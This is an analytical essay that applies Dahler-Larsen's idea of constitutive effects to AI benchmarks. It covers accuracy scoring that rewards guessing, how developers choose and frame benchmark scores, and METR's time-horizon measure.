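# Dahler-Larsen's constitutive effects and the measurement of AI capability and safety

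## What Dahler-Larsen means by a constitutive effect

Peter Dahler-Larsen is a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen who studies evaluation, including school tests, hospital targets, points for research publications, and the organisations that rely on them. His best-known idea is the constitutive effect, which is a change in a practice, or in how people understand it, caused by the way it is measured, whether or not anyone intended the change. A high-stakes school test can change what teachers teach, and after some years it may change what parents and politicians mean by a good school.

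The idea is worth trying on artificial intelligence because people judge AI largely by numbers too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A safety metric is any number or threshold used to judge how safe an AI model or its developer is. Dahler-Larsen's own examples come from schools, hospitals and universities, so anyone who extends the idea to AI has to argue that it applies there.

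His general term for such numbers is "indicator". Dahler-Larsen (2008) gives a working definition in *Konsekvenser af indikatorer* ("Consequences of Indicators"), a note for the Danish local-government evaluation institute KREVI. Roughly, an indicator is a number that people use repeatedly to judge a practice in order to inform decisions. It may come with a threshold for "good enough" or a penalty for falling short, but the definition requires neither, and journalists or politicians sometimes add the threshold years later. On this account, a benchmark score that appears once in a technical appendix is not an indicator, but it becomes one when laboratories report it with every new model and customers use it to choose between models. Strictly, the definition covers only public services, so it excludes a private company's model, but little of the reasoning below depends on who owns the practice.

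### How the idea developed

In the early years of evaluation research, the usual complaint was that nobody acted on evaluations. Organisation theorists explained this by describing evaluation as a façade. A school or hospital collected figures to satisfy the outside world and shielded its real work from them. In *Ingen kan sige sig fri* ("No One Can Claim Exemption", 2022), a history of his own concept, Dahler-Larsen explains why this view lost influence. Measurement takes up working time. In a survey he co-wrote, some groups of public employees spent an average of 4.44 hours a week documenting results, and it is hard to believe that this didn't disrupt their main work. Once funding depends on the scores, managers can no longer keep the paperwork separate from the work.

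The phrase goes back at least to Dahler-Larsen and Hanne Kathrine Krogstrup's chapter *Evalueringers konstitutive virkninger* (2001), whose title means "The Constitutive Effects of Evaluations". Dahler-Larsen (2007), in *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicator Systems*, took up the subject in English, using schools' performance data on the internet and in the news as a case where people had little past experience to go on. The KREVI note, a year later, sets the concept out at length. In it Dahler-Larsen goes through seven uses of evaluation and puts the constitutive one last, directly after the symbolic use, where an indicator system exists mainly to show that somebody is in charge. He does not think an evaluation can stay merely symbolic. Even an empty system has a real effect, because it lets politicians push the blame for a bad score down to a municipality.

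Dahler-Larsen (2011) explains the mechanism most plainly in *Sprogtest, evalueringer og deres virkninger* ("Language Tests, Evaluations and Their Effects"). People react to being measured, which social scientists call reactivity. Other people then react to those reactions, and together these reactions can produce a new reality that nobody planned. For instance, language tests for small children, which he calls "language policy dressed as inquiry" (translated from the Danish), help determine which languages count as worth knowing and whose way of speaking counts as correct.

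Stanford University Press published Dahler-Larsen's book *The Evaluation Society* in 2012. *Constitutive effects as a social accomplishment* (2012) applied the concept to one Danish school that taught immigrants under a national system of Danish tests. *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators* (2014), an article in *Public Management Review*, brought the argument to scholars of public management and challenged their habit of talking about "unintended consequences".

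### Trivial and advanced measure fixation

The 2014 article's argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of measure fixation, which the KREVI note explains with examples. In trivial measure fixation, people pursue the score at the expense of the goal but can still state the goal separately. Dahler-Larsen tells the story of the Polish furniture industry under communism, which planners judged by the tonnes it produced each year. In the story, Poland ended up with the heaviest furniture in the world. Whether or not the story is exact, the fault is easy to identify because everybody knows what a chair is for and can see that weight is a poor sign of a good one. This is close to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

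In advanced measure fixation, the indicator becomes the definition of the goal. Dahler-Larsen writes that this happens when a measurable definition of reading replaces a discussion about what good reading is. His main example is a municipality that defines school quality as high scores on certain tests. After that, it is hard to argue that the tests have low validity.

The difficulty is logical, because a critic who calls a test invalid has to name a quality that the test should capture but does not. Before the decision, a teacher can easily do this by saying that a good school also makes children curious and that the test misses this. After the decision, the municipality can answer that curiosity was never part of what it meant by quality. The teacher can still object to the definition, but that is a disagreement about what schools are for, and improving the test cannot settle it. Dahler-Larsen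 says that it becomes hard to object that the test is invalid, but he does not say that it becomes impossible. His municipality is also hypothetical, so it shows how advanced fixation would work but not how often it happens.

One can roughly tell the two kinds of case apart by asking the people involved to describe the goal without mentioning the indicator. Planners in Warsaw could have done this, but the municipality, at least officially, no longer has a goal apart from the indicator.

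### The case against "unintended consequences"

Researchers knew long before Dahler-Larsen that indicators can have unwanted effects. The KREVI note draws on Peter Smith's 1995 list, which includes tunnel vision, short-sightedness, manipulating data and lowering targets so that they are easier to hit. Smith and others called these consequences "unintended". Dahler-Larsen thinks that word assumes too much, for several reasons.

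Calling an effect unintended requires knowing what somebody intended, and researchers cannot see into the minds of ministers or officials. Dahler-Larsen (2015), in *The Evaluation Society*, an essay that shares its title with his book, scorns using official declarations as evidence of intent. In the KREVI note, though, he grants that some effects are plainly unintended.

Even if we knew everyone's intentions perfectly, we would still have to decide whose count. A ministry, a school head, a newspaper and a parent may all want different things from the same table of results, and they can acquire new aims later. Often, several evaluation systems also operate at once. In *Reflections on vocabularies in research on evaluation*, Dahler-Larsen (2016) cites a count of about thirty in Swedish education. It makes little sense to look for one purpose behind all of them.

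Writers who speak of unintended consequences usually take the side of what Dahler-Larsen calls an "evaluation architect" without saying so. This is a rational, well-meaning planner whose indicators don't work as he hoped. Dahler-Larsen asks why research should identify with this figure when society offers so many other points of view. The word "unintended" also makes a convenient excuse. Denmark had a national system that gave universities points for their staff's publications, and some universities began applying the points to individual researchers. When a ministry representative heard of this, they replied that it had never been the intention. Dahler-Larsen regards that reply as a way of disowning responsibility for a system the ministry had built.

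His last reason concerns validity. The standard diagnosis is that people find ways to satisfy an imperfect indicator without serving its purpose, and that the remedy is a better indicator. That works as long as the purpose is separate from the measure. After advanced fixation it no longer is, so nobody can show that the measurement is skewed, because there is no separate purpose to compare it with. Using a measure can also make it less valid. Dahler-Larsen imagines a language test that counts only the size of a child's vocabulary. Nursery staff drill the words likely to come up, and vocabulary becomes a less believable sign of a child's language development than it was before the test.

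Dahler-Larsen illustrates these points with published school grades. Suppose parents can look up the average grades at every school, with no adjustment for the pupils' family background. Well-off parents can use these figures, though a statistician may call them unusable because they mix the school's effect with the home's. These parents want to know where the able children go, whatever made them able, so the missing adjustment makes the table more useful to them. If they then choose schools accordingly, and schools grow more socially divided, many people will call the result an unintended harm, but a well-off parent might call it the point of publishing the grades. Dahler-Larsen takes that parent's side only for the sake of argument. He wants to show that indicators favour some interests over others, and that calling an effect "unintended" hides this.

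The validity argument is more serious than the points about intentions, because better knowledge of what the designers wanted would not help if everyone has since come to define the goal by the indicator. On their own, the points about intentions show that the word is difficult to apply. Intentions are hard to observe and seldom shared, but historians and courts deal with that every day, and a published statement of purpose is at least some evidence.

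### Where the effects appear

Dahler-Larsen sorts constitutive effects into domains to make them easier to look for. The KREVI note lists four: content, time, social relations and worldview. His 2022 history gives the same four, citing the 2014 article, while the 2015 essay adds ways of knowing as a fifth. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018), a study of how astronomers respond to performance indicators, however, finds five constitutive effects in the 2014 article.

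Content is the simplest case. PISA, the international comparison of fifteen-year-olds' school performance, does not cover history or geography. The reason is debatable, but Dahler-Larsen notes that these subjects depend on nation and place far more than mathematics does, which makes them awkward to compare between countries. He says they become less important because PISA leaves them out. He gives no figures on teaching hours or budgets, so it is better to treat this as a plausible hypothesis. The Danish national tests similarly covered reading but not writing, because writing is too hard to mark automatically.

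Most of his examples about time come from hospitals. In England, a quality system tracked how long patients in emergency departments waited before they met a member of staff. Some departments hired "hello nurses", who walked round greeting new arrivals. Other English hospitals received extra money to shorten their waiting lists. Officials counted the wait from the first consultation to admission, so the hospitals shortened the lists by holding fewer first consultations. A Danish department had three days to send a patient's doctor a letter with examination results. Some blood tests took longer, so the department sent an empty letter on time and a real one afterwards.

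By his own distinction, these are mostly trivial fixation, since anybody can still say that the aim was prompt treatment. His deeper point about time is about work whose results come late. The value of an education may take decades to show, but an indicator has to use something that can be counted now. Dahler-Larsen treats this as a limit that better methods can't remove. If a country sets targets for the third, sixth and ninth grades, it has also decided when learning must show, and schools may come to neglect whatever develops later.

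An evaluation changes social relations when it gives people new roles. A university that asks its students how satisfied they are invites them to think of themselves as customers, and teachers who know the survey is coming teach differently. The scores also rank colleagues by popularity and alter their standing with their managers. Even teachers who doubt an indicator can help spread its effects. Dahler-Larsen interviewed teachers in Danish upper secondary schools who were very sceptical of satisfaction surveys as a measure of quality, but still used good results to advertise the school because a fall in enrolment could mean that two of them lost their jobs.

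Dahler-Larsen uses "worldview" to mean the general picture of what an activity is about. Funders who judge research only by its publications treat it as a kind of production, with output to count and weigh. PISA similarly presents education as a competition between nations, which makes sense only if all countries want the same things from their schools. Effects in the other domains tend to merge into a worldview, and Dahler-Larsen compares these effects to the words, timing and roles in a play.

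Ways of knowing came last, and the example behind them is Dahler-Larsen's own experience with the Danish publication points. Supporters praised the system as objective, unlike peer review, where researchers judge one another's work. But only peer-reviewed publications earned points, so the count depended on the judgements it was supposed to improve on. Editors then began inviting him to contribute chapters. They assured him that a chapter would be peer reviewed and earn him points, and that, given his experience, they were sure the review would not lead to a rejection. He thinks readers can now learn less from peer review about whether a text is good enough to print, although the indicator depends on it more than ever. It would take a wider study to establish how common such letters were, but his experience shows how an indicator can damage a source of knowledge that it was not designed to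 measure.

### How far an effect reaches

Indicators differ in how much they change, and some have almost no effect. In the KREVI note, Dahler-Larsen distinguishes three orders of change. A first-order change affects only the words people use for problems and solutions. A second-order change is a formal decision, such as adding teaching hours for a neglected subject. A third-order change alters the institutional structure, for example by creating a new public body. He combines these orders with the four domains in a grid and leaves the cells empty for researchers to fill in.

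Danish schools show how measurement at one level can create pressure for measurement at another. In the early 1990s, international studies of reading described Denmark as a whole, which created pressure to describe individual schools too. The government set up an evaluation institute, though comparing schools was not initially part of its task. A later law made each school's average grades public, and by 2008 some people were pressing for information on the quality of individual teachers. Dahler-Larsen says the links are hardly direct or linear. Each step had its own politics, and we can't know what would have happened without the reading studies.

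The strength of an effect also depends on the organisation that receives the indicator. It may reject the figures, accept them in name only, or limit them to uses it finds acceptable. In the most extreme case, which Dahler-Larsen calls colonisation, the figures shape the practice thoroughly. He expects effects to be stronger where the figures are public and lead to money or penalties, and weaker where a profession holds firmly to its own standards. He offers these as reasonable hypotheses and does not claim to have tested them.

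Constitutive effects are not necessarily bad. According to the KREVI note, some people see them as a neat way to reform the public sector, while others see them as an ideological use of power. Some are plainly benign. The 2022 history cites a study of Dutch hospitals by Emiel Kerpershoek and colleagues, in which staff bent the registration rules for their patients' benefit, to make room for further examinations when a case was uncertain. Dahler-Larsen also finds it hard to imagine a democracy in which nobody has to account to anyone for their work.

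The concept therefore doesn't determine whether an effect is good or bad. Dahler-Larsen concludes that researchers, having given up the designers' intentions as the standard, must say openly which values they use to judge an effect. He praises Hanberger and colleagues for doing so in their work on Swedish schools, where they judged the role of parent as customer against an ideal of deliberative democracy and found that it fell short.

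## How the idea differs from Goodhart's law, and where it is weak

The constitutive effect is easy to confuse with three older ideas, because one bad indicator can illustrate all four. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Goodhart's law and reactivity both concern what happens once people care about the score.

### An accuracy test with no credit for "I don't know"

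Suppose a test gives a language model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model is 25% sure of an answer, guessing scores 0.25 points on average and abstaining scores 0. The model should guess however unsure it is, because a wrong answer loses no points. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing scores 0.25 − (0.75 × 3) = −2 on average, so the model should abstain. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores higher than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3.

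Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce, persist because of this kind of scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

The problem shows up in real scores. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web article on the same research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if one point were added for each correct answer and subtracted for each wrong one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4.

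Construct validity concerns whether accuracy measures knowledge, and one can examine that before any developer has seen the test. Here, accuracy partly measures knowledge. If knowing something includes being able to tell when you don't know it, the gap between 24% and 22% is almost uninformative, and the share of wrong answers matters much more.

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure tends to become less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it. For example, a model might know 20 of 100 answers and be 25% sure of each of the other 80. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it scores 20. If its developers train it to always guess, it scores about 40 without having learned any new facts, and it gives about 60 wrong answers.

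Reactivity describes the developers' side of this. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. They also tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who judged the remedy by accuracy would have dropped it. Grok 4's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49% to 36%.

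The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, and this remedy raised scores at every penalty they tried. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the rule in the question, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have beaten them. The experiment shows the direction of the incentive, but the researchers did not observe any company making the choice.

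The kind of constitutive effect that sets the idea apart from Goodhart's law would occur if "knowing" came to mean "answering". People would then call o4-mini the more knowledgeable model, and anyone who brought up its wrong answers would seem to be changing the subject. This has not happened among the people closest to the problem. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), around a penalty for wrong guesses. They can all still state the goal separately from the score, so this is trivial measure fixation. One sign of drift is that accuracy often serves as the headline figure for SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend it to.

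### What the law school rankings add

The main evidence for reactivity comes from American law schools, which Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Dahler-Larsen summarises the study in his 2022 history. The schools had to adapt to published rankings whether or not anyone there respected them. A dean may think the criteria unfair but can hardly ignore the rank, because it affects the school's reputation and who applies, and because journalists, funders, board members and former students all pay attention to it. The rankings are also partly self-fulfilling, since the best applicants choose the top schools and make it easier for those schools to look good.

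This last mechanism doesn't fit Goodhart's law very well. The law predicts that a ranking under pressure will drift away from the quality it is meant to track, but here the ranking helps to produce the difference it reports. If the strongest students do gather at the top-ranked institutions, a ranking that began as fairly arbitrary may pass a validity check ten years later. Someone looking for constitutive effects would still notice the change, because they ask what the ranking has altered, and even an accurate ranking can alter things.

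The concept is less distinct from Goodhart's law in simple cases. Dahler-Larsen's 2008 note for KREVI counts trivial measure fixation as one variety of constitutive effect. That would include heavy Polish furniture and a language model trained to guess, both of which Goodhart's law already explains. The concept is useful mainly in self-fulfilling cases, such as the law schools, and in advanced measure fixation, where the meaning of the goal itself changes.

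### Could a study ever find no effect?

Dahler-Larsen raises some of the most serious objections himself. In the 2022 history, he admits that his domains are so broad that they exclude hardly anything. This makes it difficult for researchers to conclude that an evaluation had no constitutive effects, and perhaps they can always find one if they look. He replies that a constitutive effect is a "sensitizing concept", not an exact empirical one. Researchers use it to decide where to look, and it acquires definite content only when they apply it in a particular study.

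This is a fair defence of the concept as a guide to research, since nobody expects a concept like "bureaucracy" to be refutable either. But Dahler-Larsen also uses it to make causal claims, such as that history and geography lose importance because PISA leaves them out. Those claims do need to be refutable, and calling the concept "sensitizing" doesn't make them so. He seems to have felt this difficulty already in 2016, when he described it as a big challenge to keep the concept sharp enough to unify findings yet open enough to inspire a search for new ones.

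Researchers can partly avoid the problem by specifying a particular effect in advance. One example is the claim that "knowing" has come to mean "answering". If that were true of AI developers, they should no longer distinguish a wrong answer from no answer when they describe what they want from a model. OpenAI's ranking distinguishes them, so the claim fails for at least one important developer. It could still be true of customers or journalists, which researchers could check separately.

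Showing that the measurement caused the change is harder. In a 2008 note, Dahler-Larsen reviews three methods and finds weaknesses in each. Researchers can ask the people involved, but people exaggerate the benefits of schemes they like and the harms of schemes they dislike. A case study can trace who did what in response to what, but the researcher may overlook effects they weren't looking for. Objective measures, such as changes in waiting times, miss everything outside the chosen measure, and they support a firm causal conclusion only in a strictly designed study.

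He also concedes that constitutive effects are relative to the observer and the observer's values. This seems less damaging, at least where researchers can count something. People with opposite values will get the same figure for how often a model abstains. They may disagree about whether fewer abstentions are a loss, and the answer depends on what the model is used for. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The concession does more damage to claims about worldview. The claim that students now see themselves as customers is already an interpretation, and a researcher who dislikes markets in education may reach it sooner than one who doesn't.

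### Why one indicator can have different effects

Even a real effect may not appear everywhere the same measure is used. Denmark's publication points were one national system, but they worked quite differently from one university to another. Dahler-Larsen cites research by Jonas Lind and by Poul Erik Mouritzen and colleagues for this, and he attributes the differences to management. Some university leaders strengthened the national system through their own local rules and others weakened it. The Danish experience suggests that managers can have quite a lot of choice in how they respond to a measure, whereas the law school study, taken alone, might suggest that organisations have almost none.

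Dahler-Larsen also studied how Danish workplaces assess their own working conditions. He asked health and safety representatives whether their workplace's assessment gave a true picture. Their answers did not correlate with whether the workplace used the assessment as documentation. He concludes that an evaluation can have consequences without anyone first agreeing that it is accurate. However, both belief in the assessment's accuracy and its use as documentation correlated with whether the workplace took any follow-up action. So accuracy, or at least perceived accuracy, still seems to matter for what people do, though it isn't the only factor. These correlations cannot settle what caused the action.

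In 2008, Dahler-Larsen had listed conditions that he thought would make effects stronger or weaker. Besides publicity, sanctions and professional values, which the previous section mentioned, he expected the following to matter:

- how firmly the indicator is built into the organisation's routines, and whether the local culture offers any resistance
- whether people find it relevant and valid for their field
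- whether other evaluation systems reinforce it or pull against it
- whether it describes institutions, departments or individuals
- whether the organisation chose it or had it imposed from outside
- how old it is, since a new indicator may attract attention that later wears off

The workplace study does not quite fit the condition about validity, because an assessment there could serve as documentation whether or not the representatives believed it. But documentation is a fairly weak effect, and perceived validity may matter more for stronger ones.

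The previous section described four ways an organisation can respond, which the same note calls rejection, hypocrisy, taming and colonisation. An AI company could refuse to report its score on an accuracy test (rejection), publish the score but ignore it when training (hypocrisy), use it only alongside an error rate (taming), or choose its models by it (colonisation). An outsider who saw only the published score could not tell the last three apart.

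### The contestability differential

Dahler-Larsen argues in his 2015 essay that an evaluation must also be less disputed than the thing it evaluates before it can affect anything. He calls this difference the contestability differential. He compares evaluating to turning a screw, where someone without a firm footing will turn themselves instead of the screw.

The gap may not open if tradition protects the object so well that nobody evaluates it, as with flags and royal families. It may also not open if the evaluation has corrupt indicators or depends on a political interest, since it may then draw so much criticism that people can no longer justify using it. Those who want an evaluation to succeed can help open the gap by discrediting the object, as politicians do when they call schools ineffective. They can also strengthen the evaluation by appealing to experts and scientific method, or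 by attaching money to the results.

Dahler-Larsen describes a conference where a lecturer attacked the use of publication counts to judge research. The presenter replied that researchers' scores correlated strongly with their reputations, which implied that the lecturer objected because he was not a good researcher. A critic could avoid that suspicion only by first earning a high score, which would give him less reason to complain.

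Dahler-Larsen doesn't discuss AI here, but his idea suggests one reason why accuracy has lasted so long. Counting right answers looks neutral, while anyone who proposes a penalty for wrong answers can be asked why it should be three points and not one or nine. Accuracy involves the same choice, since it sets the penalty at zero, but few people notice. Kalai and colleagues foresee this objection and suggest printing the penalty in the question, so that the grading is objective even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. In Dahler-Larsen's terms, they are trying to make their measure as hard to dispute as accuracy.

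The concept has trouble explaining why the rankings of American law schools worked even though the schools disputed them. Dahler-Larsen can answer that power may take the place of belief, as his essay allows, but then we need to know whose objections count. Otherwise one can attribute any success to a wide enough gap and any failure to one that was too narrow. For law schools, the relevant people were probably applicants and funders, who had little reason to object. Naming those people beforehand would make the concept testable.

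### Responsibility and repair

Dahler-Larsen holds designers answerable for an indicator's effects, which may seem unfair when those effects also depend on managers, applicants and journalists. He treats "it was never the intention" as an outdated excuse. He makes the fairly modest demand that designers find out what their system does in practice and act on what they discover. He also says that managers should answer for whether they dampen or amplify a system, and that older researchers should not tell younger ones that only certain journals count if that overstates how their field works.

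He thinks the way Denmark changed its national tests might serve as a model. Politicians changed the tests after a wide public debate, a thorough evaluation, and advice from a group of many interested parties.

Designers have less excuse when they could have predicted the effect. The 2008 note uses a check from the social work researcher Eileen Munro: if good quality produces a high score, does a high score also indicate good quality? A model that knows more will answer more questions correctly, but an accuracy test fails the check because a model can also raise its score by guessing. This was predictable before the test was run. On Dahler-Larsen's view, SimpleQA's designers would still have some duty to respond to how others use it, but those who single out accuracy for their leaderboards share the responsibility.

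Knowing that an indicator is bad doesn't tell anyone how to fix it, because the usual fixes conflict with one another. Dahler-Larsen notes that critics of a narrow indicator ask for more indicators to give a fuller picture. That adds paperwork, and soon other critics complain that the system is too big and ask for fewer. Independent measurement reduces the temptation to cheat, but it also adds paperwork. Letting the professionals choose the indicators may bring in their knowledge of the work, but they may choose whatever is easiest to satisfy. He mentions a proposal to halt new compulsory documentation unless someone first removes some of the old.

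The same conflict arises with the accuracy test. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination benchmark does little good while most other benchmarks still favour guessing, so they would rather change how the established ones are scored. They acknowledge in the 2026 paper that this remedy also has a drawback. Users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that states the penalty for a wrong answer is less like ordinary use.

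Artificial Analysis publishes several figures for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark with a penalty, and in autumn 2026 a different model led on each of the three main measures. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, with wrong answers making up 4% of the responses it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, in which a wrong answer cancels out a right one, at 54.

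A buyer who wants a single number can use the net score, but it always deducts one point for a wrong answer. The published figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If neither model changed how it answered, Fable would score higher than Carbon only with a penalty of less than about half a point.

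## How benchmarks shape what counts as AI capability

A buyer who compares models on AA-Omniscience can look up what each number counts, but companies often give a score a much broader name. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it listed capabilities including "reasoning", "math" and "general". For "general" it gave one number, 90%, the model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

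Grill (2024), in *Constructing Capabilities*, uses this announcement to argue that AI tests are performative. Companies publish test results partly to convince people that a model has some ability, and the expectations this creates can change who invests in the technology and how people use it. A bad performance can also be expensive. Grill notes that Google's market value fell by about $100 billion in one day after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in a demonstration.

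*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 studies, also calls benchmarks "deeply political, performative, and generative". It cites Grill for this, so it isn't independent support. The review mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, which suggests how much a score can be worth to a company.

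These claims are close to Dahler-Larsen's, though Grill comes from science and technology studies. The word "performative" covers two claims, that publishing a score may change what people believe about a model and that it may change the models companies go on to build. The Gemini announcement illustrates how a score could change beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that Gemini itself would have been different without MMLU.

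There is better historical evidence that measurement changed how researchers work. American funders lost faith in AI in the 1970s, after researchers promised far more than they delivered. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) describe how the defence research agency DARPA restored that trust in the 1980s with the Common Task Framework, introduced by DARPA manager Charles Wayne. Researchers worked on a precisely defined task with a numerical measure of success, and NIST, a government standards institute, supplied the test data and ran the evaluations. Funders no longer had to rely on the engineers' own accounts of their progress. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, but laboratories began testing their own systems every hour, and some joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. In Dahler-Larsen's terms, this looks like an effect on both time and social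 relations. Results on a shared test set have been the accepted sign of progress ever since.

### The scores that companies choose to show

For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025 and recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned. They then sorted the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured and compared this with how the developers described it.

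Developers vary widely in which benchmarks they report. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, including 89 (38.5% of the total) that appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME (a mathematics competition for American high-school students), appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

An AI developer can swap one benchmark for another when the results are bad, but a country that takes part in PISA gets the same test as everyone else and can't replace it. This is quite a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat AI benchmarks as comparable to PISA. A benchmark that one company mentions once hardly counts as an indicator in Dahler-Larsen's sense. It may have had some effect inside that company, but it is unlikely to have changed what the whole field means by capability.

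About three-quarters of the announcements cited at least one of the top five benchmarks for general knowledge and reasoning. Baack and colleagues looked closely at five popular benchmarks in this category. The creators of MMMU and MMLU-Pro explicitly wanted to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Baack and colleagues think ideas about AGI also influenced GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, though the evidence for Humanity's Last Exam is weaker because its creators wrote that a good score would not on its own suggest AGI. The researchers did not check how the creators of the other 226 benchmarks framed their work.

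These five benchmarks also cover a narrower range of subjects than their reputation suggests. GPQA Diamond covers only chemistry, physics and biology. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. MMLU is better balanced. If people judge general ability mostly by the science-heavy tests, they may consider a model generally knowledgeable even if it is weak in history. This would be much like the effect on content that Dahler-Larsen attributes to PISA. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias, harm or safety. Companies usually report those results in separate documents called model cards, which the study left out, so the finding applies to what companies advertise, not what they test.

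Developers disagree about what LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This is a further difficulty for the constitutive reading, since one would expect developers to agree on which ability a benchmark measures if it had come to define that ability. It is nearly the reverse of advanced measure fixation, in which one number comes to define the goal, because here companies keep the number and change its meaning to suit the product. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work mainly as "narrative devices", and developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models.

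When a capability is loosely defined, a benchmark score may more easily come to define it. Baack and colleagues found that all five general benchmarks distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. In *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how the creators defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Dahler-Larsen's imaginary municipality redefined its goal on purpose, but reasoning in AI could come to mean whatever the tests measure because nobody defines it independently of them.

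Criticism of a benchmark's accuracy may not do much to stop developers from using it either. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of the exam in the announcements came after that. Some of this is probably timing, because the exam was only a few months old when the criticism appeared, but developers didn't abandon it.

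The evidence on worldview depends more on interpretation. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) analysed how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models on their websites. OpenAI's page for GPT-5 gives writing poetry, understanding cancer risk and planning a band's world tour as examples of the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that lists like this present very different human activities as interchangeable skills with an economic value, and they trace this habit to much older ways of talking about workers. If they are right about its origin, benchmarks didn't create the habit and at most make it easier to maintain by supplying a score for each skill.

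### Time as a measure of capability

The time horizon has had much more influence than a typical benchmark. It is the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in March 2025.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculated time horizons using 228 tasks, most of them in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Engineers made timed attempts at each task, typically about four, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times, so it relied on an expert's estimate. AI models then attempted the same tasks repeatedly, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model took.

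METR's original method fits a curve to these results for each model. If h is the model's time horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and that chance is 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

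A model with a 27-hour time horizon at 50% success would be expected to fail about half of the tasks of that length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, where h is the 27-hour horizon and t is the task length. If β is 0.6, a value invented for this example, log₂ h − log₂ t is about 2.31. The task length is then 27 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 5.4 hours. Someone who accepts one failure in five would therefore call this a 5.4-hour model rather than a 27-hour one.

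Dahler-Larsen remarks that time becomes the common unit when quality is hard to measure. A hospital can count days of waiting much more easily than it can measure good care. METR's time horizon works similarly. There is no obvious way to say whether training a classifier is harder than fixing a bug, but METR can time people doing both and put the two tasks on one scale. The quality of the work mostly doesn't affect the result, because a clumsy solution that passes the automatic check counts as much as an elegant one.

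Difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time a task takes people, though. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

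Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not predict AI success at all. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between the two on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This makes it risky to read the chart as a measure of one general capability. The weak link doesn't prove that there are many separate capabilities, because the tasks might still fall on a single scale of difficulty that human time doesn't predict.

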